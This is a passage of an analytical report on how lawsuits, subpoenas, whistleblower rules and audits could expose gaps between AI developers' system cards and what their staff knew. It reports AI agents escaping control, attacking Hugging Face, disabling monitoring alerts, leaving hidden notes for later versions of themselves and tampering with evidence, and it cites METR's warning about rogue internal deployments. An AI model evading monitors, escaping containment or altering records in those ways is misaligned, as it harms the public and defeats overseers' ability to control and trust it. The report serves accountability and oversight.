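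Many of the accusations come from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit and set out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. No judge or jury has tested the claims at that point. Each side can later demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. A claim in a complaint is weak evidence unless the company has admitted the fact or the plaintiff quotes a record that readers can check.

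### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents acted without permission. In its 31-page complaint, the state accuses the company of misleading the public as well as testing its models unsafely, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

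Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The allegation covers both a knowledge gap, in which staff missed the signs, and a reporting gap, in which the people who gave the assurances had seen and understood them.

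TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports the allegation, since the company resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service.

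Other facts in the complaint also come from OpenAI. The company reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

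That admission is rare evidence of what OpenAI's staff thought, but its significance depends on when they came to think it. If researchers had asked for the monitoring before the tests, an investigator would want to know who refused and whether that person also approved the public assurances. If they recognized its importance only after the attack, the admission shows only that they learned from a mistake.

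| California's allegation | Where the evidence comes from | What is still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | What the company told the Attorney General's office | What counted as losing control, and when staff learned of each case |
| Assurances of strict controls and constant oversight were misleading | The Hugging Face attack and the warning signs before it | What the people who gave the assurances knew |
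| Agents could disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report in October | Whether staff knew this when the company gave its assurances |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's description of the company's replies | What OpenAI withheld and why; the company denies stonewalling |
| OpenAI discouraged staff from raising safety concerns | The state's account | Who did this, and which concerns staff held back |

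California also uses OpenAI's past warnings against it. Bonta notes that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Other developers may conclude that publishing a warning makes it easier for a plaintiff to prove what they knew. But a warning that appears only in an internal memo would probably look worse in court than a published one.

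OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for disclosing misalignment. These points don't directly address the claim that earlier assurances were misleading.

### More than 80 losses of control

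NPR reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

The figure of 80 has changed its meaning as people have repeated it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Bonta's office describing the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". Losing control of an agent could mean anything from an unauthorised upload to a break-in, and press accounts of the complaint do not define the term.

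It is also unclear how far the 80 cases go beyond what OpenAI had already disclosed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early August, at a security conference in Las Vegas, the company described how it had repeatedly lost control of its technology. By 25 September, its agents were known to have carried out several dozen hacks, according to a Florida court filing quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

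The date of the count matters as much as its size. If staff compiled it for the Attorney General by rereading old logs in October, OpenAI could not have included it in anything it published earlier. If they already had such a count when OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September, they would have to explain why it wasn't in the card.

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Those websites appear to include the Medicare portal. If so, the Medicare intrusion happened before the Hugging Face attack, but it is still unknown when OpenAI's staff learned of it.

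### What OpenAI gave the state

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for information around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity risks. The state sued about seven weeks later.

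California claims in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Vanguard USA takes these words from CyberScoop, a news site. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

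Both accounts could be accurate. A company chooses what to discuss in a briefing, and neither a briefing nor its external communications would show what employees told one another. If the state's description is right, the state sued without seeing most of the internal assessment, which would explain why it relies so much on OpenAI's own publications.

Companies, including innocent ones, often object that a subpoena is too broad or covers confidential legal advice, so an incomplete reply doesn't show that the missing documents are damaging. If a judge rejects the objections and the company still refuses to hand over the documents, the refusal is much more suspicious.

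### What a verdict would prove

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up any profits from misconduct, and to impose penalties.

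The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. If it instead counted the people who saw a misleading statement, the total might be far larger.

California could win on both claims without proving that OpenAI published anything it didn't believe. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company thought it was true. A nuisance claim depends mainly on the danger to the public. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but readers would need the court's detailed findings to know whether he had proved that.

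Plaintiffs disagree about what OpenAI knew. In a lawsuit filed on 29 September, the public-interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Florida, by contrast, has told a court that the agents carried out several dozen hacks without OpenAI's knowledge.

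The disagreement may partly be about whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's timeline shows that responders had found the agents' message board more than a week before the leaders handling the incident understood its significance. Courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. A judge could therefore find that OpenAI "knew" of a danger that nobody who approved its public statements had heard about. Such a finding would be as consistent with structural secrecy as with deception.

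### Florida's complaint and its sources

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). It is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, such as self-harm, violence and bad advice. The Florida Attorney General's Office claimed in its announcement that OpenAI had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

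In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all its other claims, including this accusation about OpenAI's internal assessment, "upon information and belief", which means that it thinks they are true but lacks first-hand knowledge.

Florida's account of OpenAI's leadership relies on a magazine article and a private diary, not on safety memos or test results. The article, published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, is based on interviews with more than a hundred people, and in it an unnamed board member describes Altman as "unconstrained by truth". The diary is that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Florida quotes it from press reports of a trial.

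The board member's remark is no better supported in Florida's court filing than in the magazine, because the state's lawyers added no evidence for it. In a later request for a temporary court order against OpenAI, Florida wrote that on 27 September "it was discovered" that the company and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of cases of AI products bypassing safeguards. This claim appears to come from the Axios report, which relied on unnamed sources, so the filing may not be independent confirmation of that report.

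Official statements can also contain errors. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the model behind the attack as one OpenAI had "released". But the main model was an internal prototype, which is why it had no system card.

### Brockman's diary

The diary became public because Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, Brockman had to read entries aloud to the jury. OpenAI had announced itself in 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Florida says OpenAI's executives began planning to make a profit in 2017, and quotes a diary entry saying that they "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit".

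A study of system cards needs this kind of comparison between a private record and a public statement on the same subject. But this one concerns money and control, not the danger of a model. A coalition of campaigners also understood the trial evidence to be about OpenAI's charitable mission, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Even on that subject, the diary is limited evidence, because people use diaries to try out ideas and one founder's private thoughts may not match what the leadership decided. The entries also took about nine years to become public. If evidence of what staff thought of a model took a similar time to come out, it would be useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

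### What other investigators have asked for

Subpoenas show what officials could eventually see. In August 2026, Alabama sent OpenAI one with 16 requests, the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Among other things, the state wants:

- everything about how OpenAI discovered or became aware of the July attack;
- the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing, and the related documents;
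- records of other incidents in which agents used exposed login details or broke into a system;
- material on OpenAI's rules for safe testing, including any concerns that it lacked such rules.

Alabama demands every version of each document, including drafts and annotated copies. If OpenAI withholds anything as legally privileged, it must list the date, author, recipients and subject. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when and why. Investigators could use even an incomplete answer to work out where to look.

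None of the 16 requests specifically covers drafts of a system card or the evidence behind its conclusions. Alabama could therefore receive every email about Hugging Face without learning whether anyone had softened a sentence in Astra's system card.

Other requests overlap only partly with Alabama's. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). This should keep the records from disappearing but doesn't give anyone access to them. A June subpoena from a coalition of 42 states covers advertising, health data, children and models that flatter their users, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). These topics matter to consumers but have less to do with weapons, cyberattacks or escaped agents.

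The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national law against deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole AI industry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, while Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack. Such inquiries can take years, and the commission generally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so the public may learn little from this one for some time.

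### What employees have said

Named former employees have mostly criticised OpenAI's priorities, not its claims about particular models. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling very capable AI, wrote in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Leike was in a good position to judge and put his reputation behind the statement, but it is too general to compare with a system card.

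In April 2025, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and nine other former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring. Their letter, described in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*, was about who should control the technology. It is evidence of distrust among former employees, but not of hidden test results.

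An account of why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o comes closer to showing a reporting gap. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and officially attributed this to falling use. According to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal, executives had admitted internally that they did not have the model's harmful effects under control. GPT-4o tended to validate whatever its users did, which made it popular, but also dangerous for some of them.

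If the Journal is right, OpenAI gave the public an incomplete explanation. The official reason, that use of the model had fallen, may also be true. Records of the decision would show how much each reason counted, and whether executives were worried while OpenAI was still presenting the model as safe.

#### How much anonymous accounts can show

Readers usually can't tell whether an anonymous source attended a meeting or heard about it from a colleague, or whether the source has a grudge against the company. A careful reporter will know more, so readers are partly trusting the reporter.

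Anonymous accounts are most useful when they describe specific events that leave records. Alabama's subpoena cites a 24 July Reuters story in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI took a week to notice the attack and that a model left notes that seemed meant for later versions of itself. In August, OpenAI broadly confirmed both points, saying that it had linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and that agents had been leaving one another messages.

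Employees' accounts are much less useful for showing how many employees share a view. Suppose 200 of a company's 4,000 employees think its system cards understate the danger. A persistent reporter could find two dozen critics among them, but could also find two dozen if 2,000 employees held that view. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the number of sources whether the critics were 5% of the staff or half. Some of the two dozen may also be repeating the same colleague's story.

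One employee's warning does not establish the company's internal assessment, because other staff may have investigated it and found a good answer. An anonymous account can show that somebody raised a concern, but readers also need to know who received it and how they responded.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing some employees for reporting problems or making them sign contracts that prevent it. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

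Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, although an executive accused in a report doesn't have to receive it. This could reduce structural secrecy, since a tester's warning would reach officers and directors without passing through several layers of summaries. It would also create a dated record, making it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

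SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a worrying result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 does not protect any employee for going to a newspaper.

Whether SB 53 protects an employee also depends on the kind of danger. An employee who knew that a system card misrepresented a catastrophic risk could report it, because the law bans such statements. But the agents' posts on the German wiki fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee who thought OpenAI should have disclosed them might not have been protected.

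Employees may also fear consequences that the law doesn't address. In 2025, OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to subpoena groups that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, both groups complained that OpenAI had demanded their communications with its former employees. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Whatever the purpose of the subpoenas, a former employee who had talked to either group in confidence could reasonably worry that OpenAI would find out.

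Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas in a public post, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". His post shows that a senior employee could disagree openly. SB 53 would not have covered the post, because it was addressed to the public and was about the company's legal tactics.

### What discovery could still show

The documents released in a lawsuit are an unrepresentative sample of a company's records. The company's lawyers decide which records match a request and which they can withhold. The other side then picks the most damaging lines from what it receives, and the company answers with more favourable ones. Judges may also keep trade secrets out of public view. Someone who reads ten alarming emails can't tell whether thousands of other messages in the file are similar or reassuring.

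A single dated email can prove that an executive read a warning before approving a statement. But to learn how worried the staff were in general, an investigator would need all the relevant messages or a random sample, like the 100 messages that Wijk and colleagues picked when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". In its case, California could ask for the list behind the figure of 80, with the date of each loss of control and the date staff recognised it. Its lawyers could then compare those dates with OpenAI's public assurances and ask the people who wrote those assurances, under oath, what they had read.

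The answers might help OpenAI. The assurances would look like honest mistakes if the authors had asked the testing team whether its controls were working and received no warning. But the assurances would be much harder to defend if the team had objected in writing.

The minutes of OpenAI's internal safety committee could be even more useful, because they could show what the committee concluded about a model before the public read the system card. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that required the committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report.

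But the public may never see any of this. Myrow cautions that court cases reveal what happens inside technology companies only if the parties don't settle before trial. If OpenAI settled by agreeing to pay a penalty and improve its safeguards, the public wouldn't learn what its staff had concluded unless the settlement also required it to publish the records.

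## Internal records that would show a gap

An investigator who gains access to a developer's files, whether through a court or by invitation, will find far more than anyone can read. The investigator can start by taking one sentence from the system card and asking which records its author should have relied on.

The table pairs eight groups of records with the claims they test. The mismatches are invented examples.

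| Record | Claim in the card | What a mismatch would look like | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete test logs | The model succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks | Staff ran the test five times and published the lowest score | Testing team and contractors |
| List of checkpoints | The results apply to the model on sale | Staff ran the biology tests on a version from before the last month of training | Training team |
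| Test settings and their changes | Testers tried to bring out the model's full ability | Staff cut the time limit after a run came close to the threshold | Testing team |
| Drafts with comments | The wording reflects what staff concluded | "We could not rule this out" became "we found no evidence", with no new test in between | The card's editors, legal staff |
| Threshold decisions, dissent and sign-offs | The model is below a danger threshold | The biology lead objected in writing, or signed after the release | Safety committee |
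| Monitoring alerts and incident tickets | Serious misbehaviour is rare | Staff closed a batch of alerts unread | Security team |
| Logs of internal deployment | Staff use the model only with the safeguards described | Agents were at work three weeks before the safety review | Engineering team |
| Board and committee papers | The leadership considers the remaining risk low | Directors saw a higher estimate than the public did | Company secretary |

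Not all internal records can show a reporting gap. A test log, for example, shows only what staff could have known. To show that the company published something it didn't believe, an investigator also needs evidence that someone responsible for the system card saw the result in time to change it.

### Test logs, checkpoints and settings

A complete test log covers every attempt, including those that crashed or that staff threw out. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of hacking tasks on average. In one run of 20 tasks, it has about a 21% chance of scoring 10% or less. If staff run the test five times and publish the lowest score, the chance that the published score is 10% or less rises to 68%. The published run would be genuine, so a reviewer would need the records of the other four to detect the selection.

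Staff often have a good reason to discard a run, such as a broken tool. The log should include that reason, so that an investigator can check whether staff were as quick to discard low scores as high ones. Logs also go missing for innocent reasons. A program that crashes may save nothing, and teams delete large files to free up storage.

Checkpoints are easy to confuse because one model may have several names. In a November 2026 report, METR referred to three unreleased Anthropic models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the company uses different codenames internally. Someone who searched Anthropic's files for "Model 3" might wrongly conclude that the model didn't exist. Old checkpoints also take up a lot of storage, so a developer may have deleted the version it tested and be unable to repeat the test.

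Settings include the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts. Staff may overwrite the settings file with each new run, leaving only the last version. An investigator also needs to know whether the model saw the test questions in training. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said the model was trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had also trained it on the public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set that Anthropic says it did not train on, so the extra training need not have inflated them. But readers could not have found the error in the card without the list of training data.

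### Alerts, incidents and internal use

People read very few of the alerts that AI agents set off. About 30,000 agents at a time worked on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* One monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to a person.

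If a developer with such a system reports that serious misbehaviour is rare, the claim depends largely on software having picked the right 50. An investigator would want to read some of the other 99,950. A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor was running and the agents couldn't evade it. Charnock and colleagues mention that a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An investigator would also want to check incident tickets marked "resolved", since the label shows only that someone closed the ticket.

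Logs of internal deployment should show when staff started using a model, what it could access and who supervised it. Charnock and colleagues would also ask how long agents work without human direction, which could range from seconds to days, and which uses the company prohibits. An investigator could compare the company's answers with the logs. The logs can mislead too, because an agent may act through an engineer's account, and a log of the main platform will omit work done elsewhere.

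METR jointly assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A written policy on internal use is therefore poor evidence that the use is safe.

### Decisions, drafts and board papers

An outsider traced a mismatch in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report to the underlying record. The company had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," it wrote.

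Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR called Anthropic's sentence "not accurate" and expected the company to correct it.

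The survey was also weak evidence for the other 15. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for "ruling out" a higher danger level, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure.

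This is a small reporting gap. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the Opus 4.6 system card, and METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it needed evidence from outside the report to reach that view. Still, the final tally alone would not have revealed the error, which METR found only because Anthropic gave it details of the follow-up.

Sign-offs should show who approved a rating, what they had read and whether anyone disagreed. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk "very low" in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. By 1 September it had raised the rating to "low" in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Dated committee papers would show whether anyone had already argued for "low" when the July card came out.

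Drafts are weak evidence on their own because a draft records what one person proposed. An editor who replaces "we could not rule this out" with "we found no evidence" may be softening a finding or may have received a new result. Five days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment in its card from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic's stated reason was that the original promise, in the Opus 4.5 card, had used the narrower wording, which anyone can check. Without that explanation, the edit looks like a weakened promise. Most drafts don't come with an explanation, and comments are often lost when an editor accepts the changes.

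Stray internal messages have the same problem and less context. An engineer who writes "this thing is terrifying" may be joking, or may have seen one odd result that a colleague explained an hour later. The message is much stronger evidence if a test log from the same day supports it and the person who approved the system card replied to it.

Formal records have almost the opposite weakness, because people who write minutes and board papers know that a regulator, judge or auditor may read them. The writers may record that a committee "discussed cyber risk" without mentioning who objected, and executives may give the most sensitive news orally. An investigator learns more by comparing the minutes with the testing team's notes from the same week, because the two were written for different readers.

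### Claude's share of the work and the speed of progress

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the speed of AI development that was attributable to AI. Five days earlier, it had announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both statements can be true, though they seem to conflict.

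The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude counts as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work.

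A share of the work is different from a rate of progress. Suppose, for simplicity, that these shares describe how long the work took before AI. Claude now leads tasks that took 26% of the time, collaborates on tasks that took 64%, and does little on the other 10%. The overall speed-up would be:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.64/c + 0.26/l)

Here c is the factor by which collaborative tasks have sped up, and l is the factor for tasks Claude leads. If Claude did the tasks it leads instantly but saved no time on the others, development would be only 1.35 times as fast. If l is 5, the overall speed-up is about 1.7 when c is 1.5 and about 2.1 when c is 2. The 26% is therefore compatible with an overall speed-up below or above 2, and the result depends heavily on the tasks Claude doesn't lead.

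The real connection is looser than in this formula. Experiments still have to wait for computers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company. AI also changes which work gets done. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because a company may give its agents thousands of tasks that it would never have paid people to do.

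Employees' estimates don't settle the question either. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. By October, employees with access to the best internal model put their gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express. That gain would be far more than enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate, but far too small by Anthropic's. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

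METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of studying internal data, estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval.

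Anthropic's finding is barely consistent with METR's central estimate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The word "sustained" also leaves room for disagreement, because a recent burst of progress may not last.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Four kinds of record would help most:

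- Staff's estimates of the speed-up before 22 September, with dates and the models they included. Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, according to thezvi, and METR's is higher than a later card's 1.7 because it counts unreleased models. One of those finished training in July.
- Records of computing power, hiring and who or what produced each improvement, to separate AI's contribution from other causes.
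- The time that similar projects took in 2024 and 2026, including waits for computers and human review.
- The 15,000 task descriptions, so that people could rate a sample again. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic itself recognises the risk in having AI judge AI's work.

A memo from mid-September with an estimate of AI's contribution at a sustained 2.3 times would show a reporting gap in the card. If every estimate at the time was below 2, the developer reported honestly, even if later evidence shows the estimates were too low.

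METR saw much of this material, including scores for unreleased models, data on headcount and computing power, and internal analyses. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. But Anthropic withheld some information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a company report on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy.

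METR did find a discrepancy in an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. After reviewing the public and private versions along with other internal data, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is better evidence of a gap than any comparison of public documents, because METR saw internal material as well as the public report. It would be a reporting gap if Anthropic's staff had already reached the higher estimate in August, and a knowledge gap if they had the data but read it differently.

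### Keeping records complete and unaltered

Someone could have edited, backdated or deleted any of these records. Developers can guard against this by keeping an audit trail, a running record of who did what and when, so that later changes are visible. California's five-year rule doesn't protect these records because it covers only the unredacted originals of published documents.

Time stamps establish the order of events, but a computer's owner can change its clock, and copying a file may give it a new date. A stamp from an outside service is harder to fake. Access logs show who opened a file and when. They could show, for instance, that the executive who approved a system card had opened a warning two days earlier, but not that the executive had read it.

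A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. A developer could send an outsider the hash of each test log on the day of the test without revealing the log's contents. If a court later obtained the log, the outsider could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the file since the day of the test.

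A hash can't show whether a file was accurate when it was hashed, or whether the developer left another file out. The developer can make deletions visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that removing an entry breaks the chain, but this won't reveal a test that nobody logged.

A changed hash does not show that the change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online documents, recorded a new version of the page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 9 September 2026, with a different 64-character code, apparently a hash. The only difference was in the list of related publications beside the card, and the tracker counted no sentences added or removed.

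Developers could also register a plan before each important test, as drug companies do for clinical trials. The plan would name the checkpoint, the tasks, the number of attempts, the threshold and the acceptable reasons for discarding a run. Staff could depart from the plan if something went wrong, but they would have to explain why. A developer could get around this by running the test informally first and registering only the version it liked, so an investigator would check the logs of computer use for test runs that predate the plan.

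AI agents may tamper with the evidence themselves, a problem most older record-keeping systems didn't have. Some agents did this in small trials during the Hugging Face attack. Logs of what agents do therefore need to be kept on a system the agents can't change.

### Safety cases

Even a complete archive doesn't show how staff got from the evidence to their conclusion. A safety case is meant to show that reasoning. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence attached to each step. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

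Anthropic's February argument about automated research was not set out as a formal safety case, but it can serve as an example. It had three main steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields.
3. A model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.

METR agreed with the first step, but only after drawing on outside evidence. It thought the second step was probably right, but that Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly. It disagreed with the third because AI could still speed up progress enormously by running every experiment, even if people chose the direction. A reader who saw only the conclusion that the risk was "very low" could not have known which step was weakest.

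A good safety case would also link each step to a specific record and state what would overturn that step. For the first step, the record might be the survey responses, with a rule that the company must reconsider if more than two employees disagree. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

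A developer can still write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, so the case has the same weakness as other formal records. Dated drafts and written objections would help show whether the argument came before the decision.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A case written at that stage could cover models that never get a system card, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. A case for the July tests would presumably have relied on the agents being unable to reach the internet. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, three days before the attack began. If a broken assumption required stopping the test, OpenAI would have had to halt it that day.

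## How auditors can check a safety document

An auditor checks a developer's claims against evidence that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues divide the job into two tasks. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and also judges its systems and practices against a standard, such as its own policies, the law or the industry's best practice. An auditor who only verified claims could confirm every sentence in a system card and still miss that the model was dangerous.

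### Six methods

Suppose a system card reports that a model succeeded on 12 of 100 hacking tasks and that the company considers the risk low. An auditor can check this by working backwards, asking who wrote the sentence, getting the summary that person used, tracing it to the test log and counting the successes. The auditor then tries to find out how the company decided the risk was low and what the people who decided had read. If the log contains 30 successes and the card's editors knew it, or if the safety committee had called the risk high, the auditor has found a reporting gap.

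An auditor who works backwards from the card's statements to the records can't find omissions, because they check only subjects the developer chose to write about. If staff left out a second test in which the model succeeded on 60 tasks, every sentence in the card would still match its record.

To find that second test, the auditor has to work forwards from the records to the card. The best starting point is a list that someone compiled for another purpose, such as the log of jobs on the company's computers or the invoices from testing contractors. The auditor picks out every test of the model and looks for each one in the card. Turner and colleagues found the unpublished antidepressant trials by starting from the FDA's files instead of the journals. This method can't find tests that the list omits, and a list from the safety team may omit the same tests as the card. Some tests will be missing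 from the card for an innocent reason, such as a broken tool, and the auditor can check that reason.

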